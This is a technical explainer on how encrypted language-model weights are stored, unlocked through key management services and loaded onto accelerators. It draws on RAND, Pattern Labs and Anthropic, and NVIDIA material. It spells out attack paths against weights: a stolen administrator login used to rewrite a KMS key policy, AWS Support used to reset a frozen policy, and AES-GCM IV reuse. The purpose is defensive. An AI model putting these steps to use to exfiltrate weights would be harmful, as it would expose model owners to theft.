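# How encrypted model weights are stored, unlocked and loaded onto AI accelerators

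## What happens between a stored model file and a running model

The weights of a language model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. They are stored in files between uses, and a company that values its model encrypts those files so that anyone who copies them can't read the weights. The chips that run the model can't use ciphertext (the encrypted form), so software has to turn it back into plaintext (the readable form) somewhere between the storage service and the chip. Much of the model's security depends on where that happens, who controls the machine then, and which readable copies remain afterward.

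The chips are AI accelerators, processors built for neural network arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. An accelerator sits inside a server, called the host, which has its own ordinary processor (CPU), memory and disks. The accelerator also has its own fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which must hold the weights while the model runs.

### Why a stolen copy works at once

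*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts, focuses on the weights because they contain the result of all the expensive computing, data and research that go into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. It is hard to keep secret because many employees know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

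Nothing in a weight file ties it to its owner's servers, so the owner's customer monitoring and account bans don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. The owner also can't take back a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

For example, a model with 400 billion weights, or parameters, at one byte each fills 400 GB. An H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so the operator splits the model evenly over eight accelerators, with 50 GB on each. The remaining 30 GB per chip is room for the data the model produces as it runs. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, or 200 GB for this model, because models compressed that far still perform decently.

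### Why the chips need plaintext

Running a trained model is called inference, and it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A layer receives a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a table of weights W, so that each output is a sum of products:

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

Ordinary encryption is designed to remove any arithmetic relation between a number and its ciphertext. If a chip multiplied encrypted weights by an input, decrypting the result would produce garbage.

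Homomorphic encryption is the exception. Its schemes allow addition and multiplication on ciphertexts, so that the decrypted result is the right answer, or close to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025), in *Confidential Inference Systems*, a guide to running models without exposing them, judged it too immature for inference at scale. The field has moved quickly since. In September 2026 Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a 128-token input, roughly a hundred words, in 366.4 seconds on one H100. Two months later You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, reported 25.3 seconds for a prompt of that length on eight H100s, and 21.6 seconds on eight of NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. Even 21.6 seconds is a long wait before the answer begins, and the 400-billion-parameter example is fifty times larger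 than the 8-billion-parameter model. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of twenty such systems, put the gap between encrypted and plaintext inference at roughly four orders of magnitude.

Even a much faster version of these systems would not help a model owner, because they encrypt the user's prompt but not the weights. Fan and colleagues state that their server holds the weights in plaintext and that protecting them is outside the system's goals. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes a computationally intensive extra step, called key switching, that isn't needed when multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext weight. For models of commercial size, the weights therefore have to be readable inside the chip, but a designer can still control who else can access them.

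### The path in eight stages

1. Encrypt. The owner takes a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights and usually comes as several files or shards, and encrypts it with a symmetric key, the data key.
2. Store. The owner uploads the encrypted shards to object storage, a network service such as Amazon S3 that keeps large files and returns them on request. The storage operator now holds 400 GB of ciphertext.
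3. Fetch. A server that is going to run the model downloads the shards, either to a local disk or straight into memory.
4. Obtain the key. The server applies to a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and uses or releases them according to a policy. In the common arrangement, envelope encryption, the data key lies beside the files, itself encrypted under a wrapping key that stays in the KMS.
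5. Decrypt on the host. Software on the CPU turns the shards back into plaintext in the server's memory, though some designs leave this step to the accelerator.
6. Copy to the accelerators. The host sends each of the eight chips its 50 GB.
7. Serve. The model answers requests, and the weights stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as it runs.
8. Unload. The operator stops the model or loads a different one, and the software marks the memory as free. Marking memory as free does not by itself erase it.

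The middle stages can overlap, with the software decrypting one shard while another is still downloading. But each byte goes through the stages in the same order.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk or in a storage service, and encryption in transit protects data on a network. Both are old and routine. The lowest of RAND's five security levels, SL1, already calls for at least 128-bit encryption of the weights in storage and across untrusted networks. SL2 raises the strength in storage to 256 bits and puts the keys in a key management system. Neither kind of encryption protects the weights after stage 5, when they become data in use, held in the memory of a running machine. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read that memory. Confidential computing is the collective name for hardware meant to prevent this.

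The basic unit of confidential computing is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The hardware also switches off debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. The term "encryption in use" slightly overstates the protection, because the data is encrypted in memory but the processor still computes on plaintext.

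A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that protects an entire virtual machine. Cloud operators divide a physical server into virtual machines using software called a hypervisor, which can normally read all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. Existing software runs inside a CVM with little change. But, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the protected area also includes an entire operating system and its services, and a flaw in any of them may expose it. An accelerator is a separate device, so the protection has to extend to it too. Some accelerators, including the H100, have a confidential mode for this.

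Attestation lets a remote party check whether any of this is in place. As the machine starts, it computes hashes of its firmware, operating system and programs. The hardware puts these hashes, called measurements, into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier then compares the report with a list of approved values, and the result can determine whether the key is released in stage 4. NVIDIA's *Scope* describes a design for running a provider's encrypted model on a customer's machines, in which the key authority releases a production key only after the CPU, the GPU and the virtual machine have all passed attestation.

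### Three parties, and an attacker who owns the building

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference service. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret. The infrastructure operator, often a cloud company, supplies the servers and wants to show that it cannot read what runs on them. The user sends prompts and wants to keep them private. None of the three needs to trust the others, and each assumes the others might try to steal data.

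One organisation can fill two of these roles. When a provider ships an encrypted model to a bank that runs its own servers, the bank is both operator and user, and the provider wants the bank to use the weights without ever holding them in readable form. A laboratory with its own data centre is both owner and operator, so the distrust is within the company, between the people responsible for the model and everyone with an administrator's password.

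Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker completely controls everything outside the TEE, including its host, the network, and the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. A designer therefore doesn't have to guess whether a given administrator is honest, careless, bribed or hacked. Under this assumption, the attacker already has the 400 GB of ciphertext, so the designer has only the key and the plaintext left to protect.

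Products do not fully meet this assumption. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* promises protection against a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory or an intruder who looks for unencrypted weights on the disk. It excludes physical attacks on the hardware, side channels (secrets leaking through timing or power use), flawed inference code inside the CVM, a corrupt administrator of the key service, and denial of service, since an operator can always shut the machine down. The exclusion of physical attacks is probably the most awkward, because the infrastructure operator houses the machines. In practice, "everything outside the TEE" means everything that an attacker can reach through software.

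### What RAND asked for in 2024, and what has changed

RAND designed its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, to defend against states. An SL5 system could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The experts disagreed deeply about what these levels should include, but RAND reports that they overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, even though nobody thought the GPU versions were ready for production in mid-2024.

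SL4 therefore calls for confidential computing "when available", on three conditions. First, the TEE must include protection against physical attack. RAND noted that GPU implementations lacked this protection. Second, the weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. Third, the TEE may run only signed code that was specified and audited in advance, and this code may only decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response.

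In stage 4, most systems keep the key in an outside service, which sends it to the TEE after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's condition on keys as effectively ruling this out and requiring a key service inside the TEE itself, which they say is hard to build where the TEE has no permanent storage. On that reading, even a well-made commercial deployment with attestation and a careful key policy falls short of SL4.

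At SL5, RAND gives the owner the option of keeping the weights on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of device. The device would be modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant box that uses cryptographic keys on request and never reveals them, but it would hold the weights themselves, not just their key. It would perform inference and limited fine-tuning and have no function for outputting the weights, and its hardware would enforce these limits. RAND expected all production deployments at this level to use such devices, but knew of none in existence.

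RAND (2026) later extended the framework from weights to algorithms. In May 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). Its mechanisms include confidential computing environments and the encryption of stored and transferred models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. In the same month the US standards agency NIST released a draft on confidential computing in the cloud, by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*.

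The most direct successor to RAND's top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, a co-lead of the task force guessed in the talk *Security* that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

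RAND's SL4 conditions do not specify which chip contains the TEE. Thiergart and colleagues place it in the accelerator. Weights must arrive there still encrypted, and the accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. It must re-encrypt any outgoing data before restoring that access. Host administrators must not be able to override these protections. The draft therefore removes stage 5 of the eight stages and moves decryption to after stage 6. It also requires encryption on the links between accelerators, which matters for a model spread over eight of them, and tamper protection wherever plaintext exists, including the compute cores.

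They also argue that auditing each program separately is not enough, because a hostile host could run individually harmless operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. One remedy they consider is firmware that accepts only an approved order of operations.

No commercial accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues discuss meets all these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, still depend on a TEE in the host's CPU for memory isolation and code verification. Vendors' threat models still exclude physical attacks, an omission RAND criticized in 2024. New security features in chips take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

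## Encrypting the weight files before they are stored

Training leaves the weights in plaintext on the owner's machines, and encrypting them for storage creates a second copy without removing the plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the leftover plaintext may be easier to steal than the encrypted copy, and that an insecure backup can make the encryption pointless. The owner can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext as soon as the encrypted copy exists. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the owner can also train and encrypt inside a TEE, so that the plaintext never exists outside one.

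### Server-side and client-side encryption

With server-side encryption, the owner uploads plaintext and the storage service encrypts it before writing it to disk. When an authorised caller requests the file, the service decrypts it and returns plaintext. Amazon S3 has done this by default for every new file since January 2023. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk from the data centre or buys a discarded one. It doesn't protect them from someone who steals the login of an employee allowed to read the files, because the service decrypts them for anyone using that login. It also doesn't protect them from the storage operator, whose systems handle the plaintext. In a stricter version, the caller also needs permission to use the key, so a login that covers only storage gets an error, but the plaintext still passes through the operator's machines.

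With client-side encryption, the owner encrypts the files before uploading them, so the storage service holds only ciphertext. A stolen storage login, a public bucket or a dishonest storage administrator can then expose only 400 GB of unreadable data. To read the weights, an attacker needs access to the key, either on a machine that uses it or by changing the rules of the service that protects it. Anyone who controls the storage can still delete or alter the files.

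Against an attacker who controls the storage itself, server-side encryption protects nothing, and only client-side encryption is worth having.

### Envelope encryption

A KMS can encrypt data itself, but not at this scale. AWS KMS, Amazon's service, accepts at most 4,096 bytes in one encryption request, so a 400 GB checkpoint would take almost 98 million requests. The owner would also be sending every weight to the KMS in readable form. Envelope encryption avoids both problems by sending the KMS only a key:

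1. The owner's software asks the KMS for a new data key. The KMS generates 256 random bits and returns them twice, once in plaintext and once encrypted under the wrapping key.
2. The software encrypts the weight files with the plaintext data key.
3. It erases that key from its memory and stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted files.
4. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped key to the KMS. If the policy allows the request, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns it.
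5. The server decrypts the files with the data key.

The owner can replace the wrapping key by rewrapping the 32-byte data key, without re-encrypting the 400 GB of weights. The data key is the weak point because it exists in plaintext on every machine that encrypts or decrypts the model, and anyone who copies it there no longer needs the KMS to decrypt the weights.

### How AES-GCM encrypts a file

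Steps 2 and 5 usually use AES-GCM. AES (Advanced Encryption Standard) uses a key to turn one 16-byte block into another. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) extends AES to long files and detects tampering. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) is still the NIST standard for GCM.

The software gives GCM a key K, the plaintext and an initialization vector (IV), a value that must be different for every encryption under the same key. The usual IV is 96 bits long. GCM appends a 32-bit counter to it, encrypts the result with AES, and combines the output with the plaintext block by block:

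C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV, i + 1)

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which flips a plaintext bit wherever the AES output has a 1. Applying the same operation again restores the plaintext, so encryption and decryption are nearly the same computation. The blocks don't depend on one another, so many processor cores can work on a file at once.

This step alone gives no protection against tampering. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knew the file's layout could reverse the sign of a chosen weight without learning its value. GCM therefore also produces an authentication tag, normally 16 bytes long. The software encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret number H, and then computes a polynomial in H from the blocks X_1 to X_m, which contain the ciphertext, any additional data and their lengths:

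S = X_1·H^m ⊕ X_2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H

The tag is S ⊕ AES_K(IV, 1), where S is computed using multiplication in a finite field with 2^128 elements. A server that decrypts the file recomputes the tag. If it doesn't match the stored tag, decryption returns an error and no plaintext.

Each IV must be unique under a given key, a requirement Dworkin calls almost as important as the secrecy of the key. If the owner encrypts two successive checkpoints with the same key and IV, the AES output is identical for both. An attacker can cancel it out by XORing the two ciphertexts, which shows exactly which bits of the weights changed. If one checkpoint later becomes public, the attacker can compute the other. A repeated IV will also probably reveal the hash subkey H, which lets the attacker forge valid tags.

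### Whether a model can be too large for one key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights may be too large to encrypt safely with one key, especially if the owner uses that key for many models or encrypts the same weights repeatedly. The 2007 standard gives two limits that can be used to check this.

Dworkin limits a single message to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, because the 32-bit counter would repeat values in a longer message. A 400 GB checkpoint therefore needs at least six separate encryptions. In practice an owner would use far more, smaller messages, because a server shouldn't use any plaintext before checking its tag, and it has to process the whole message to do that.

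The other limit is on the number of encryptions. If software picks its IVs at random, two may match by chance. Dworkin requires the probability of a repeat to be at most 2^−32, so he allows at most 2^32 encryptions per key, about 4.3 billion. The table applies this limit to the 400 GB model, with chunks of 64 MiB and of 4 KiB, the size of a typical memory page.

| | 64 MiB chunks | 4 KiB chunks |
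|---|---|---|
| Encryptions for one copy | 5,961 | 97,656,250 |
| Chance that two random IVs match | about 2^−72 | about 2^−44 |
| Full copies allowed under one key | 720,511 | 43 |
| Space for IVs and tags | 167 KB | 2.7 GB |

Encrypting one model stays far below the limit with either chunk size. But a training run that saved a checkpoint every hour under the same key would pass the limit in less than two days with 4 KiB chunks, and in about 82 years with 64 MiB chunks.

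The limit doesn't apply if the software uses only 96-bit IVs that it builds by counting. Dworkin suggests using 32 bits to identify the machine and 64 bits for its running count, so eight servers could each encrypt a shard under the same key without repeating an IV. Counting suits weight files because their chunks are already numbered. But a job that crashes and restarts its count from zero under the same key will repeat IVs, which is dangerous if the weights have changed. Dworkin requires implementations to guard against this when they lose power.

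A stricter measure gives the warning more support. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft for internet protocols, collect bounds on an attacker's chance of telling AES-GCM output apart from random data. For a single key the bound is

(s + q + 1)² / 2^129

where s is the total number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of encryptions. The example model has 25 billion blocks, which gives about 2^−60, or one in a quintillion. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, sets its ceiling at that same figure. So one copy of one model uses up what TLS allows a key, and the size of the chunks makes almost no difference, because s is so much larger than q. A thousand copies would raise the bound to about 2^−40.

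Dworkin is much more lenient about total volume. He calls 2^64 blocks a reasonable limit for most applications, although at that volume the bound in Günther and colleagues' draft reaches one half, which gives no assurance. Both figures concern telling ciphertext from random data, which is much less than reading the weights, and one in a trillion is still a small chance. The warning is therefore right about keys that an owner reuses for years but overstated for a single model. The remedy is also easy, since a fresh data key for each checkpoint takes one more request to the KMS.

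These limits may change. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), NIST reported that participants at two workshops had called the 2^32 limit a significant problem because busy applications have to change keys often. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant, wGCM, which uses 32-byte blocks and would allow 2^64 encryptions per key. NIST also intends to remove tags shorter than 96 bits. As of June 2026, it had not written the draft itself, so the 2007 limits still applied.

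### Keeping the chunks in order

A valid tag proves that a chunk is intact, but not that it is in the right place. An attacker who controls the storage could swap chunks 17 and 18, leave out the last hundred chunks, or insert chunks from an earlier checkpoint that used the same key. Every chunk the server read would still pass its check, and the server might load a broken model or an old version that lacks a safety fix.

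GCM can partly protect against swapped chunks through its additional data, which the tag covers but the software doesn't encrypt. Dworkin's examples for a network message include its sequence number and protocol version. For weights, the owner can use the model's name and version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks. The server supplies the values it expects, and a chunk from the wrong place or version fails to decrypt.

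Authentication tags don't protect against someone who has the data key, and every server that loads the model has it. An intruder on one server could encrypt altered weights, compute correct tags and put the files back into storage, where the other servers would load them. To prevent this, the owner adds a manifest, a file that lists the hash of every chunk in order, and signs it with a private key that only the owner has. The servers have only the matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. With 64 MiB chunks and 32-byte hashes, the list for the example model takes up 191 KB. With 4 KiB chunks it would be over 3 GB, so the owner would hash larger groups instead.

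Rollback is harder to stop, because if an attacker restores an old version's files along with their manifest, the files still match the manifest and its signature is still valid. The server needs to get the lowest acceptable version number from somewhere the attacker can't write to. The owner can build that number into the server's approved software, or have the KMS refuse to unwrap the data keys of retired versions.

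These checks help keep the weights secret as well as correct. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a bug in the code that parses model files could let an attacker take over the program inside the TEE, where the weights are in plaintext. A server that checks the signature and tags before parsing never passes an attacker's file to that code.

### Shipping the weights as a container image

A company that sends its model to many customers also needs a way to package the encrypted files. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a method that the software company Red Hat is exploring with Tinfoil, an open-source project for confidential AI. The method packs the weights into an encrypted container image. Container images are the standard format for distributing cloud software, and nearly every cloud platform has tools to store, copy and download them. The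 model provider encrypts and signs the weights before publishing the image, so the registry and the customer's administrators hold only ciphertext. Once the customer's machine has passed attestation, it may download the image, and the provider releases the decryption key to it. The machine decrypts the weights only in the TEE's encrypted memory.

The format also solves part of the ordering problem. An ordinary container image already includes a manifest with the hash of each layer. A server that requests an image by the hash of its manifest can receive only that exact version, but if it uses a label such as "latest", the registry can send any version, including an old one. Red Hat mentions the signature but not how a server would reject an outdated image. It presents the work as exploratory and doesn't promise a product.

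### Stealing ciphertext to decrypt it later

An attacker may copy the encrypted files now and wait until they can be decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several things that could make the copy readable later, including a break-in at the KMS, a mathematical breakthrough, cheaper computing and quantum computers. The owner can't re-encrypt the stolen copy. The model will lose commercial value as better ones appear, but if it can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon, it will still be able to do so in ten years.

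The AES-256 layer is the least likely to fail. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2^80 AES operations could cost less than a million dollars in 2025. That many guesses would have a 2^−48 chance of finding a 128-bit key and a 2^−176 chance of finding a 256-bit key. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, the best known general method for such a search, would still need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES that the company's researchers found in July 2026 using an AI model. The attack works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires, and it affects no system in use.

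The data key is more exposed, because it often travels under public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key and only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The common public-key methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rest on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. How much this matters depends on the design:

- AWS KMS by default wraps data keys with another AES-256 key. A thief who copies the bucket gets the wrapped key too, but it is as hard to break as the files.
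- Some systems wrap the data key with the recipient's public key. Red Hat's design appears to be one, since the provider releases a private key to the TEE. If the method is RSA or elliptic curves, whoever breaks it can read every image copied before then.
- In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the KMS encrypts the data key to a temporary public key from the TEE and sends it over TLS. An attacker needs a recording of that exchange as well as the files, and anyone who controls the network can make one.

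Server-side encryption is less secure than any of these because the weights themselves cross the network protected only by TLS. An attacker who can break the TLS encryption needs only a recording of the upload to recover them.

The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are called post-quantum cryptography. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two easily confused announcements in late 2026 concerned the move to post-quantum cryptography.

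On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than earlier ones when the problems are extremely large, which ML-KEM's are not. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speedup depends on a quantity called the degree, which is only 256 to 1,024 in the standardized schemes. ML-KEM also reaches its higher security levels by adding components of degree 256, not by raising the degree. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, tried to estimate how many operations the attack would need. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue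 the transition to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the methods. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems by years, to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information"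 to decrypt when they can.

Outside experts disagree about which methods are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) replies that the NSA's earlier guidance already listed the same algorithms, so their appearance in the new advisory proves little. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk, as Tsai also reports. Prince's assumption is the sensible one for stored weights, because the owner can't withdraw a stolen copy if a method thought to be safe turns out to be broken.

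None of this gives an owner a reason to re-encrypt 400 GB of AES-256 ciphertext. The owner only has to rewrap data keys that depend on RSA or elliptic curves, use ML-KEM on the connections that carry them, and sign manifests with ML-DSA so that nobody can forge the owner's signature. Rewrapping protects only against later thefts, because a thief who already has the files and the old wrapped key doesn't need the new one. Destroying the old private key stops that thief from stealing it, but not from computing it from the public key.

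## Who holds the key and who can change the rules for using it

An attacker who has copied the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key needs only one successful request to the KMS to read the weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends on the rules for which requests the KMS accepts, and on the people who can change those rules.

### From knowing a key to having permission

A cloud key management service (KMS) keeps its wrapping keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), the tamper-resistant devices that RAND wanted to adapt to hold whole models. An HSM generates each wrapping key and unwraps data keys inside the device, so someone who copies every file in the owner's account still doesn't have the wrapping key.

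As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, a person using a KMS needs permission to call the decrypt function, where before they needed to know the key. The owner can attach conditions to that permission, log its use and withdraw it, none of which is possible with a key that someone has copied. But someone has to be able to edit the permissions, and that person can grant access even if they never had it themselves. The change also applies only to the wrapping key, since every server that loads the model still receives the data key.

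On AWS, every wrapping key has a key policy that lists who may do what with it. No one, including the key's creator, can use the key unless a policy or a grant (an individually issued permission) allows it. But if the owner creates a key through AWS's programming interface without writing a policy, AWS adds a default one that gives the whole account full access. Administrators can then give out permissions through IAM, the account's general permission system, as AWS's *Default key policy* explains.

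Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a security company's guide to Amazon's own type of TEE, gives an example of a policy that is easy to misread. One entry names the account's root user, its most powerful login, and the other names a TEE running approved code. The first entry lets any login that an administrator has authorised in IAM use the key, although the policy appears to let only the root user and the TEE decrypt.

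### Three places to put the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key. The most convenient is the cloud provider's KMS, in an account that belongs to the model owner. The provider already runs the HSMs, some of these services can check attestation themselves, and a server can request the data key again after a restart. But the account's administrators can gain access to the key by changing its policy. The provider in effect has access too, because it has physical and network access to the service and could bypass its rules. Trail of Bits thinks the encrypted connection to AWS KMS most likely ends outside the HSM, so a malicious insider at AWS could in theory interfere with requests before they reach the HSM.

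The owner can instead run a KMS on a machine it controls, either in its own building or at a different cloud company. The provider that hosts the model then can't reach the wrapping key. The owner has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the stored keys and write code that checks attestation reports correctly. A mistake in that code could give the data key to an attacker's machine. A restarted server can load the model only if it can reach the owner's KMS. The owner also needs an HSM or a protected backup so that the keys survive a restart of the KMS. This placement stops an attacker from using the cloud account to edit the policy, but the owner's KMS also has rules and administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy therefore seems too strong.

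The last option is a KMS inside the TEE that runs the model. The TEE generates the key and never releases it, so neither the provider nor the owner's staff can read it, and requests for it don't cross an outside network. The owner still has to build the KMS, and restarts are a serious problem. If the TEE has no permanent storage and can't generate the same secret number again, it loses the key when it stops, and nobody can decrypt the 400 GB of ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, though they warn that this complicates the engineering.

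The AI company Cohere already runs a service that works somewhat like this, but for the keys that protect users' requests. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, each confidential virtual machine generates its own keys when it starts and shares them only with machines that have passed attestation, so any replica (another running copy of the service) can decrypt a user's request. If every machine stopped at once, users could encrypt their next requests to a new key. If the same happened with keys for weights, the owner would have to encrypt the weights again from another copy, which would need its own protection in the meantime.

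### How an administrator's login opens the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness of the first placement with a model owner whose AWS administrator account falls into an attacker's hands. The attack needs no special skill:

1. The attacker gets the login, for example by tricking an employee, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider.
2. The attacker looks through the account's storage and finds the encrypted shards with the wrapped data key.
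3. The attacker identifies the wrapping key. On AWS this is easy, because the wrapped data key carries a reference to it.
4. The attacker edits the key policy to allow their own login to decrypt.
5. The attacker sends the wrapped data key to the KMS and receives the data key in plaintext.
6. The attacker decrypts the weights on any machine.

The encryption and the HSM work as designed throughout, but they don't stop the attacker. A rule that only an attested TEE may decrypt doesn't either, because the attacker can delete the rule in step 4.

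AWS's standard roles separate key administrators, who manage a key, from key users, who can encrypt and decrypt with it. AWS warns that administrators can give themselves the permissions they lack, because they can change the key policy and create grants. People who manage a key's tags can sometimes control access as well. Under the default key policy, an attacker who can edit IAM policies can add the permission there without changing the key policy. To know who can read the weights, an owner therefore has to count everyone who can change any of these settings, which is usually a longer list than the people with permission to decrypt.

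### Separate accounts and several approvers

The simplest defence is to keep the files and servers in one cloud account and the wrapping key in another that has very few administrators. AWS's *Change a key policy* explains that the AWS tools for editing a key policy don't work on a key in another account, so an attacker who controls only the serving account can't get past step 4. NVIDIA similarly gives the release policy and the HSM's configuration to a separate key-release authority.

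The administrators of the key account can still edit the key policy. If that policy allows the serving account's machines to decrypt, an administrator of the serving account can start a machine with the same permission and request the data key. Attestation defends against this. A single administrator of the company's login system may also be able to reset passwords in both accounts.

Requiring several people to approve a change prevents one administrator from making it alone. In April 2026, AWS extended its approval system to the import of root certificates into its payment-key service (AWS, 2026). The import can now require approval from two or more people, even if the requester already has the necessary permission. The system covers a fixed list of operations, so an owner has to check whether it includes changes to a KMS key policy. Fortanix's external key manager can require several administrators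 to approve a change to a key's permissions, which is the change the attacker makes in step 4.

Approval schemes depend on the approvers being different people. In February, AWS (2026) began emailing approvers a six-digit code that they must enter to vote, because an administrator of the login system could otherwise reset their credentials and vote in their place. An attacker who also controls the approvers' mailboxes can presumably still vote for them.

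The owner also has to check which actions need approval. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes an HSM cluster reserved for one customer, whose administrators sign approvals with keys that Google never holds. A quorum of administrators, such as three of five, must approve disabling, enabling or deleting the cluster, but creating and using keys needs no such approval. An attacker with ordinary permission to use the wrapping key could therefore unwrap the data key without the administrators' approval. The scheme also creates a new risk of losing the model. The cluster shuts off automatically unless the customer renews it at least every 730 days with the administrators' approval, and if too many administrators lose their signing keys, Google can't restore access.

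### Policies that nobody can change

An owner can also try to freeze the policy. Trail of Bits shows how to do this on AWS with a statement that denies everyone, including administrators, the right to replace the policy. In Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, the owner can mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it, according to the API reference *KeyReleasePolicy interface*.

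AWS's version has a gap, because AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, explains how a colleague could exploit this. Bob writes a policy under which only he can administer a key. Alice, another account administrator, deletes Bob's login and replaces the account's contact phone number with her own. She then tells AWS Support that the key has accidentally become inaccessible. AWS checks that no administrator can reach the key, has Alice create a new login, and calls the account's number, where Alice confirms the request. AWS then resets the policy and makes her new login the key's administrator.

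The trick requires several permissions at once, and a company can block changes to the phone number with an organisation-wide rule. But two and a half years later, Trail of Bits still treated AWS Support as a way around a frozen policy and did not know how AWS verifies such requests. On Azure, Microsoft runs the service that enforces the immutable mark, so the owner still has to trust Microsoft.

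Freezing a policy also makes mistakes permanent. If the policy accepts only one version of the server software and someone finds a flaw in it, the owner can't withdraw approval from that version or let a patched one get the key. The policy can instead accept any software with the owner's signature, which allows updates, but then a thief who steals the signing key can approve a program that outputs the weights. I would freeze a policy only if the owner expects to replace the model and its key soon.

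### Keeping the wrapping key outside the cloud

An external key store combines the provider's KMS with a key manager that the owner runs elsewhere. AWS's *External key stores* explains that AWS KMS encrypts a data key twice, first with a key in AWS's HSMs and then with the owner's external key, so neither AWS nor the owner can unwrap it alone. Every request passes through a proxy that the owner controls and includes the caller's identity. The proxy can therefore refuse a login that an attacker has just added to the key policy, but it can't detect an attacker who uses a login it already accepts. AWS KMS removes the last layer of encryption, so the plaintext data key still passes through AWS.

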